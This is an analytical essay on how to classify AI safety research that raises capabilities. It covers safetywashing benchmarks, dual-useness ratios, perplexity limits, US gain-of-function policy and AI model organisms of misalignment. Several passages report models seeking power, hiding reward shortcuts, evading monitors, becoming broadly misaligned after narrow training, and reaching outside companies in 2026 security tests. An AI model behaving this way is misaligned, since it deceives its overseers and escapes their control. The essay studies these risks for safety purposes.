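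Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities others are already developing. Another objection is that a well-meaning organisation has to advance capabilities to stay ahead of careless rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and think the same resources might reduce more risk if used for safety research.

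They say less about the objection that safety work gives people false confidence and leads companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they answered that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, so this was mainly a problem to guard against in future. Leading companies now publish long safety assessments, and Anthropic's audits have already missed serious misalignment.

The two measurements can't detect this effect because they don't measure how people respond to a method. A better anomaly detector might leave a model's accuracy unchanged but lead a hospital to let the model work without supervision. The measurements also miss some benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress indirect influences on safety, such as an organisation's attitude to it, which no benchmark would capture.

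They also supplied a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to help researchers analyse the risks of their own safety papers. Many authors wrote superficial impact statements for NeurIPS, which suggests that an outside reader would need to check these self-assessments.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

The proposal works only if the safety metric measures something other than capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested this for many common benchmarks. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capabilities as progress in safety.

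They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the results in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests, *PC₁*, that best brought out the differences among the models. Each model's score is the weighted sum of its results:

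*capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ*

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while the smallest Qwen model listed scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then gave the models safety tests, scoring each test so that a higher result meant a safer model. For each test, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' results and their capabilities scores. This correlation depends only on how the two measures rank the models, so 100% means the rankings are identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives a selection of the results.

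| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
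| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study largely tracked the models' capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these tests by building a larger model and report the result as progress in safety.

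The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to measure calibration. One is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. They split it into two parts:

*Brier score = average of (share correct − stated confidence)² + average of share correct × (1 − share correct)*

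The Brier score has two parts. The first measures calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. The second shrinks as the model approaches 100% correct, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

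Verbal arguments were a poor guide to which safety tests would correlate with capabilities. For example, one could argue that resisting trick inputs is a separate skill from intelligence, since clever people are no less vulnerable to poison. This was roughly right for jailbreaks but wrong for ANLI, an older test of tricky sentences, which had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety test designers to report how strongly their tests correlate with capabilities.

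Instructions from a test's designers may not be enough to prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only for comparison with the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues blame such practices partly on public relations, competition for grants, and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research.

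The study is a stronger test of benchmarks than of research projects. It compares different models, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to compare a model with and without a method. A high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score better, but a method that improves the score might not make a model more capable. For example, a model could learn to stop repeating a popular myth about bats without getting better at mathematics.

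Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. They are right that capability gains can't be advertised as safety progress on this test, but a test that ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their capabilities mostly measures capabilities. The negative correlation for MACHIAVELLI is more relevant to loss of control. It suggests that more capable models sought more power, at least in text games, so a capability gain can't be assumed to make a model safer in this respect.

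All of these correlations come from models available by mid-2024 and may have changed since. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI measured something distinct in earlier models, and recommend rechecking tests as training methods change. They also advise safety researchers to avoid problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. On this view, much work on truthfulness would be redundant even if it did no harm.

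### The dual-useness ratio

Benchmarks can show how a method affects today's models, but what matters is whether people will be able to align much more powerful ones. The forum post that proposed a "dual-useness ratio" considers that outcome directly, comparing how much a project improves the chance of success with how much it shortens the time until powerful AI arrives.

The post's author criticizes RLHF because it helps a great deal with the alignment a company needs to sell a product but much less with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The author also expects that many people who join AI companies to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a ratio just good enough to defend to their acquaintances.

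A better ratio of safety gains to capability gains does not always mean a larger benefit. Suppose project A raises the chance of successfully aligning powerful AI by 0.1 percentage points and brings that AI one day closer, while project B raises the chance by 2 points and brings the AI 40 days closer. Project A has the better ratio, but to tell which project has the larger benefit, a funder also has to know how much each lost day lowers the chance of success by leaving less time for all other safety work.

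| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in chance of success | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| Time lost | 1 day | 40 days |
| Ratio | 0.1 points per day | 0.05 points per day |
| Net effect if a lost day costs 0.01 points | +0.09 points | +1.6 points |
| Net effect if a lost day costs 0.06 points | +0.04 points | −0.4 points |

Project A has twice the ratio of Project B, but if each lost day cancels out 0.01 points of safety gain, B does almost 18 times as much good. A funder who chose A for its higher ratio would give up most of that benefit. The ratio would be a better guide if there were 20 projects like A, because together they would gain as much as B with half as many lost days. If there is only one such project and plenty of money, the funder should compare net effects.

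If a lost day takes away 0.06 points, Project B does harm. Whether to fund it therefore depends on how many points a lost day takes away, which nobody knows and which may change. In a simplified model from the same debate, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once could do 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 27 years, a project that completed all 900 person-years of divisible work but brought the AI three years closer would leave only 24 years for the four problems that each need 25.

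The model is extreme, since few research problems take a fixed minimum time to solve. But it explains why some people reject the argument that a project is worthwhile because it advances alignment more than capabilities. The project may advance a part of alignment that would not have been the bottleneck.

### What research unlocks, and for whom

Steiner developed the technology-tree model largely because ratios summarise a decision about research without showing the reasoning behind it. In the model, a technology is good if giving it to everyone for free would improve the chance of reaching safe superintelligence before a dangerous kind. Whether a technology is good therefore depends on what people have already discovered and what they will do next.

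Measured gains in safety and capabilities are not enough for a team to decide whether to publish a method, because the risk also depends on what other builders still lack. Suppose the method makes AI agents more robust. Publishing it may let others complete a dangerous agent if robustness is the only thing they lack, but it changes little for now if they also lack a good form of long-term memory. The team would measure the same gains in both cases.

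Steiner suggests that researchers imagine the consequences by asking whether other people would like to use the result and how they might use it for something unrelated to alignment. Someone with enough influence can aim for the shortest route to safe superintelligence that stays away from dangerous superintelligence. Anyone else should work out which approach to AI is likely to dominate and do research that favours its safe versions.

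This is better advice for a researcher than for a regulator, because two careful people may draw different trees. In the comments on Steiner's post, one reader suggested that the computers of 2023 were too limited for any AI to take over, so no discovery was immediately dangerous. Another reader believed the hardware was already sufficient and only a better algorithm was missing. A method for improving algorithms would look fairly harmless to the first reader and alarming to the second.

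The size of a project's effect also depends on how many other people are doing similar work. Steiner estimates that a researcher working on the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence has the equivalent of only about ten competitors among the 300,000 people in AI. Adding one researcher to a group of ten increases its size by a tenth. If ten people would take five years to find a method, and the work divided evenly, an eleventh would bring it forward by about five months. The five years is an invented figure and Steiner's ten is a guess, but the example shows why a small project's side effects may not be negligible even though the AI industry is large.

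*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the related defence that work on capabilities does little harm if others would soon do it anyway. It quotes Christiano using this argument to defend RLHF, and replies that markets become efficient only when people with the relevant knowledge compete hard, so a useful idea may go unused for some time. This reply is strongest for ideas that interest few people outside safety research, and weaker for improvements that every AI company is already looking for.

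### Accelerating some capabilities on purpose

The discussion so far has treated capability gains as a drawback of safety research. In 2026, some safety researchers argued for deliberately pursuing certain capabilities because AI systems will need them to help with alignment. Philosophical reasoning is the usual example. An AI that is good at programming can run experiments on honesty, but it may not help decide what honesty requires or whether an argument about future systems is sound.

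Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued that AI systems can take over alignment research only if they are broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions. They would rather hand the work to less capable systems because this is safer, so they want to improve the skills that alignment needs without speeding up general capabilities too much. Wei Dai considered improving AI systems' grasp of strategy so that the systems could help people arrange a pause in development, but warned that this could also make things worse.

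*Anti-Slop Interventions?* gives a related reason to think alignment and capabilities research may share goals. It treats as plausible John Wentworth's view that the most likely cause of disaster is "AI slop", meaning work that looks good but isn't, rather than AI systems scheming against people. If that is right, making AI systems reason more reliably could prevent a catastrophe, but it would also make them more useful for everything else.

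One critic objected that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and capabilities research. The critic argued that current models reason poorly about vague questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and that fixing either fault would also help them design new AI systems. In an earlier case, researchers found that models solved more problems when told to think step by step. This looked like a harmless trick for getting better answers, but it worked across many subjects and helped to inspire today's reasoning models.

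Faster progress would also hurt projects that mainly need time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power. The critic added that better philosophers would not be enough, because people couldn't safely hand alignment research to models they didn't trust. Trust may be the harder problem, since more capable models may acquire research skills anyway.

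A researcher who builds training data for conceptual reasoning replied that skills often don't transfer so widely. Suppose one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, wanted AI models to debate ethics in it. That person could greatly improve the models' Ainu without improving their ethical reasoning. Skill in moral philosophy may similarly not transfer to AI research, where a prediction eventually turns out right or wrong. AI companies also spend so much on making models better at AI research that a small outside project would add little.

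The same researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but that no company is trying to develop. For example, an AI with better strategic reasoning might be better at finding flaws in the systems that monitor and restrain it. Few other people would be working on such a skill, so a safety project could improve it a lot. Scores on a measure of general capabilities might hardly change, even though the improvement is directly relevant to loss of control.

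Neither side has much evidence about how far skills transfer. The critic would be persuaded by cases in which researchers improved a narrow skill with a method that did not work for other skills. The two-step test could help find such cases. A team could train a model on philosophy, then test it on philosophy, on designing new AI systems and on getting around monitors. Results from a small model might not hold for a large one, but they would be better than guessing.

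### Can anyone measure capabilities?

All of these comparisons need a way to tell how capable a model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity for this purpose. The proposal concerns the pace of the whole industry rather than safety research in particular, but if the industry had a shared measure of capabilities, safety researchers could use it too.

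Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, and before each one the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average over *N* tokens:

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual token)*

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

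Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so a limit based on perplexity would work no matter how much of AI development is automated. According to a passage of the proposal quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, further transformative capabilities are expected when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to exceed a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

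OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it.

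Mowshowitz also points out that the figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved enormously in that time, mostly through the training that follows pretraining. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised this as the first of three objections to using loss as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

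oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives figures for several OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index means better results on tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

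This objection is especially serious for classifying safety research because RLHF and many other alignment techniques are applied after pretraining, so they leave the original model's loss unchanged. If perplexity were the measure of capabilities, RLHF would have no capabilities externality, and the long dispute about its effects would be settled by definition.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change their figures through their choice of training data or test format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of a model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity limits would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing AI.

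Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss, though chosen for safety, would push companies to make models more capable through more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and models have learned during such training to take shortcuts and hide them.

Even honest figures from different companies are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, according to oaoage. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to a common limit. Pachocki acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that the figures don't account for later training, and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

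The capability index has different weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes building such an index by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But Epoch AI, the research group that maintains one, acknowledges that developers can make a model look more capable than it is by training it for particular benchmarks.

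The units are also partly arbitrary. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This affects any ratio of safety gains to capability gains. If a method raises a safety score by five points and a capability index by two, the ratio of 2.5 depends on how someone chose to space the two scales. Ren and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their correlations by comparing only the order of the models. Comparing order can show whether two measures are correlated, but not whether a safety gain justifies the capability gain that comes with it.

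Kaplan wants developers to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Safety researchers could use some of these measures in their own projects. If an experiment taught a model to evade monitors but left its loss and benchmark scores unchanged, researchers would detect the danger only by testing for evasion directly.

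## Is "gain-of-function research" a better name?

An experiment that teaches a model to evade monitors is dangerous because of the property the model gains. The LessWrong reader who objected to "dual use" borrowed biology's term "gain-of-function research" for such work. Since 2012, the US government has repeatedly tried to define which life-science experiments need special oversight, and its rules show how such a category works in practice.

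### The 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) had two categories of risky experiment. Category 1, dual use research of concern (DURC), covered research whose results someone could misapply to cause serious harm with little or no modification. A project qualified only if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin and experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as making the agent more virulent, harder to detect or resistant to treatment.

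Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which can spread widely among people and which an experiment has made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade existing immunity. It also included recreating an extinct pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A poisoner could use a method for making a listed toxin harder to detect, but a toxin can't start an epidemic, so that method would belong in Category 1. An experiment that made a bird flu virus spread easily among people would belong in Category 2.

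Research can fall into Category 2 even if nobody would misapply it. An enhanced virus could cause a pandemic if a laboratory worker accidentally caught it and went home, so reviewers had to consider accidents as well as theft. The policy distinguished biosafety, which prevents accidental exposure and release, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. A project that met the definitions of both Category 1 and Category 2 went into Category 2, where the federal department, the research institution and the funding agency all oversaw it.

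These categories support the LessWrong reader's objection. Officials used "dual use" for results that people could misapply, and they needed another term for organisms that are dangerous in anyone's hands. The policy referred to "enhanced pandemic potential" instead of "gain of function" because the latter was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance.

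### The 2026 ban

President Trump ordered new rules in May 2025, when the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, brought back the term "gain of function" with "dangerous" in front. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

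The policy bars federal money for any project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, if the project could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to detect.

Each verb covers a different situation. A team "seeks" an outcome if it sets out to make a virus more transmissible. A vaccine team "achieves" the same outcome if its virus unexpectedly becomes more transmissible. The "substantial risk" wording covers a team that has another aim but could have foreseen the result. Good intentions therefore don't exempt a project, although reviewers should weigh its possible contribution to medicines and vaccines.

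Projects that could lead to one of the seven outcomes can receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed them. The researchers must submit a plan that includes any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. If they later find that their work may meet the definition, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report an unexpected gain, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

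The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent, but the policy applies once they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning it. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational work.

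### Why biologists call the wording vague

The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the line between dangerous and "potential" gain-of-function research is ambiguous. The line is indeed ambiguous. Under the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but "substantial risk" is not defined. If experts thought an experiment had a 3 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, its designers could not tell from the policy whether they needed a review or had to abandon the experiment.

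Some of the vagueness comes from a deliberate change of method. The 2024 policy used lists of agents, which are easy to check but may omit a new danger. The 2026 policy covers any biological agent and relies on people to judge the risk. Lipsitch now thinks the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

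Tuberculosis research shows the drawback of a broad definition. The 2024 policy left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list for DURC. In 2025, after the president's order, officials suspended 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. They also objected to suspending antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

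Biologists disagree about what counts as gain-of-function research, even though they have studied transmissibility and virulence for generations and can measure both. AI researchers who adopt the term could have the same problem, with less experience to guide them.

### What the scheme would mean for AI

In AI, the closest thing to the organism is a trained model together with the software and permissions around it. A model's abilities depend partly on that setting, whereas a virus keeps most of its dangerous properties in any setting. The same weights can run a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent that writes code and spends money, so a reviewer would have to classify the whole system.

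The table pairs the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy with possible counterparts in AI. The counterparts are loose, and no government has adopted them.

| Outcome in biology | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | Making a model better at causing damage, for example by attacking computer systems |
| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine | Making a model able to get past defences that worked before |
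| Making an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Making a model's bad behaviour survive retraining or escape monitors |
| Making an agent more stable or transmissible | Making a model able to copy itself and keep running elsewhere |
| Changing which hosts an agent can infect | Making harmful behaviour carry over to new tasks or systems |
| Making hosts more susceptible | Making people easier for a model to persuade, or less able to supervise it |
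| Recreating an extinct agent | Rebuilding a dangerous model that its developer had deleted |

The row about susceptible hosts covers changes in people, while all the other rows concern what the model gains. It could include research that leads people to hand decisions over to AI without checking, so the scheme can cover some passive loss of control.

Some of those gains are abilities and others are tendencies. Biologists don't need this distinction, because a virus has no goals and does whatever its structure allows. An AI experiment might give a weak model a strong tendency to deceive, or make a well-behaved model much better at hacking. Either change would supply only part of what a loss of control requires. "Gain of function" is a natural name for the improvement in hacking but an odd one for the tendency to deceive.

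Containment limits a model's opportunity to do harm. A laboratory can cut the model off from the internet, restrict what it may do and guard its weights against copying. But a leak need not involve the weights. The closest AI has come to a laboratory leak was in the cybersecurity tests of 2026, when models' actions reached outside companies while the models kept running on their developers' computers.

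The biology policy's exemption for computational work would cover every AI experiment if it were applied literally. A virus designed on a computer still has to be built in a laboratory, whereas running an AI training program produces the model itself. An AI scheme would therefore need a different boundary, perhaps between describing a dangerous model and training one.

Another possible boundary is between measuring an ability and increasing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. In practice the two overlap. To find out what a thief could do with a stolen model, testers may have to train the model on harmful tasks, which gives it some of the ability they want to measure.

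### Model organisms of misalignment

The clearest deliberate case of gain of function in AI is a model organism of misalignment, an AI model that researchers train to have a harmful tendency so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued for this work in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). At the time, researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well during training to pursue another goal later. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger described the programme as a response to a long theoretical discussion of how AI systems might fail.

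Researchers can check their auditing tools on a model that colleagues have deliberately made deceptive. If the audit finds no deception in that model, it has failed, whereas the same result for an ordinary model proves little.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed studying the ingredients of an AI takeover separately, then combining them in one demonstration. They also distinguished degrees of realism. In the least realistic cases, a model shows a behaviour because researchers trained or told it to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. A result is more worrying if the behaviour appears under special conditions, or in training much like a company's normal process, and most worrying if it appears even though the developers tried to prevent it. How much help a model needs to go wrong is therefore a rough measure of how far away the real failure is.

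They argued that either result would be useful. If misaligned models were hard to make, alignment would be easier than feared. If such models were easy to make, researchers would have evidence to show companies and governments, as scientists had evidence of ozone damage before the Montreal Protocol.

They acknowledged that the plan meant building models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. But they argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause serious harm, that the work would adjust existing models without making them much more capable, and that nobody would release the results to the public. They also recommended starting early, while the models that could show a given failure were still small.

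The reply about weak models no longer holds for leading systems, which have since broken into real companies, but it still holds for small ones. Researchers can often study a dangerous behaviour in a harmless form, for example by testing whether a monitor catches sabotage that only deletes an unimportant file. But some failures may appear only in models clever enough to recognise a test, and researchers can't learn much about those from small models. The argument for starting early therefore becomes a reason for more caution with each new generation of models.

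Hubinger and colleagues also took their name, "model organisms", from biology, but it sounds less alarming. A model organism is usually a species such as the fruit fly or the mouse, which scientists study because it is convenient. "Gain of function" suggests a virus that scientists have made more dangerous. Both names can describe the same deceptive model, so funders may form very different ideas of the risk depending on which name they hear.

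### Emergent misalignment

Training can also give a model a harmful tendency that nobody intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an early accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text it should have penalised. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anybody stopped it.

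That accident came from a bug, but in 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues found a less obvious way to make models misbehave. They trained models on a narrow task, writing insecure computer code, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When OpenAI repeated the study, its model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans. One explanation is that the training taught the model what kind of character it was playing, as well as how to write the code.

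In a later experiment, the same team added 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup and composer, to a model's training data. The model connected the facts to Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. Qureshi notes that the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit because no single fact was objectionable.

Reviewing a proposal in advance would probably not catch a case like this. Researchers who expected only insecure code were not seeking broad misbehaviour, and before 2025 few experts would have seen a substantial risk of it. Only the word "achieves" in the biology test would cover the result. Now that the effect is known, a reviewer could reasonably consider similar training risky from the start, so the same experiment might fall under a different part of the test.

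An AI laboratory could copy the duty to stop and report. A team that found an unexpected harmful tendency would pause the training, restrict access to the model and tell a reviewer within a day. This would work only if the team tested the model's behaviour outside the training task, since a model can write the expected code perfectly while changing in other ways.

The harm from emergent misalignment also depends on what the model can do. A small chatbot that identifies as a dictator is offensive but can't take over anything. Evans suggested that good behaviour might spread from narrow training in the same way, which would make the effect useful for alignment.

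### Where the analogy helps

The main advantage of "gain of function" is that it doesn't require a malicious user. Under the 2026 biology policy, a reviewer considers what an experiment might produce and what might follow, whoever is running it. "Dual use" is a poor description of Google accidentally training a model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned, because nobody misused anything. "Gain of function" fits better because the model became harder to monitor, much as a biological agent might become harder to detect.

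The name also directs attention to changes researchers can test for, such as whether a model evades monitors more often after an experiment than before it. Researchers can't directly measure how much a project changes the chance of losing control of AI in ten years, but a reviewer could require a test for evasion without first settling how soon superintelligence will arrive.

The two-part definition also has the advantage that it can exclude research on small models. A toy model built to be deceptive meets the first condition, because its makers sought a dangerous tendency, but it fails the second if it couldn't cause serious harm. The same experiment on a leading model with internet access could meet both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible information sharing for AI gain-of-function research, particularly because advanced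 models might turn out to be much more dangerous than their makers expected.

### Where it breaks down

The most common objection to the name is that nearly all AI research adds functions. In the discussion of *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, one reader wrote that "All technological development is gain-of-function research on matter." Another reader answered that the dispute in biology is only about certain functions. Engineering a bacterium to make insulin also adds a function, but nobody worries that it will cause a pandemic. On this view, AI researchers need a list of dangerous functions, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

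Such a list is harder to write for AI because customers pay for many of the dangerous functions. The post admits that the unwanted abilities it had in mind differ from ordinary capabilities only by degree. Hardly anyone wants a more contagious flu, but software companies want models that find flaws, and many employers want agents that work for days without supervision. A definition limited to unwanted abilities would leave these out, although they could contribute more to a loss of control than anything a safety laboratory creates on purpose.

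Software is also easier to copy than a virus. Someone who steals a model's weights can make thousands of perfect copies, and a publicly released model can't practically be recalled. But a copied file does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large model requires expensive computers. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* discusses a deliberately made component that could lead a model to interfere with its own training. The post argues that publishing such a component would help malicious people, but that it would be unlikely to spread by accident because someone would have to insert it into another model. This argument is reasonable for an inactive component but less reassuring for an agent that can act on other computers by itself.

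Biologists and AI researchers both argue that defences need something to be tested on. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that gain-of-function research helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines. An officer of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban. In AI, a ban on making misaligned models could leave developers with monitors that nobody has tested on one.

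The argument may be stronger in AI, because companies might produce a misaligned superintelligence by accident, whereas some engineered viruses would probably never exist if scientists didn't make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme cuts the chance of such an accident by a tenth but adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster in the laboratory. If the accident was 20 percent likely, the total risk falls to 18.1 percent, but if it was 0.5 percent likely, the total rises to 0.55 percent. People who think misalignment is unlikely unless someone creates it deliberately should therefore worry more about model organisms than people who expect it by default.

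Researchers are not the best judges of those numbers for their own projects, because they may be attached to the work and because those who worry least about a risky experiment are the most likely to run it. The 2026 policy addresses this problem with independent review, which AI laboratories could adopt whatever they called the research. A federal funding ban would be harder to copy, because private companies pay for most work on leading AI models. The policy acknowledges that even in biology, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation.

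The name also carries political associations. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, many people have connected gain-of-function research with the disputed theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Joe Borelli's Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) compares AI development in general to such research and calls the 2026 security incidents AI's version of "lab leaks". Borelli wants mandatory incident reports but expressly rejects a ban like the one in biology. The comparison gets readers' attention, but because it covers the whole AI industry, it does little to distinguish a risky safety experiment from an ordinary product.

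Finally, some safety research could raise the risk without giving any model a dangerous property. For example, critics of RLHF worry about the investment and competition that followed it, and a falsely reassuring audit doesn't change the model.

### Other names

Other proposed names describe information or overall risk. The table compares them with "dual use" in its ordinary sense and with "gain of function".

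| Name | What it describes | A case it fits | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Something people can use for good or harm | A training method that also helps censors | An accident in an honest team's test |
| Gain of function | A new or enhanced property | Training that makes a model harder to monitor | An audit that falsely reassures a company |
| Information hazard | A risk from spreading true information | A paper that explains how to get past a monitor | A badly isolated test that nobody publishes |
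| Exfohazard | Information that becomes dangerous once widely known | A safety team's discovery about making models more capable | The same unpublished test |
| Risk-increasing research | Work that raises the overall risk | Any of these cases, if the forecast is right | None in principle, but people may disagree about what belongs |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011. *What are information hazards* explains that it means a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The harm need not involve malice, so the term covers a careless company as well as a terrorist. The 2026 biology policy uses the term in its definition of significant negative consequences for society.

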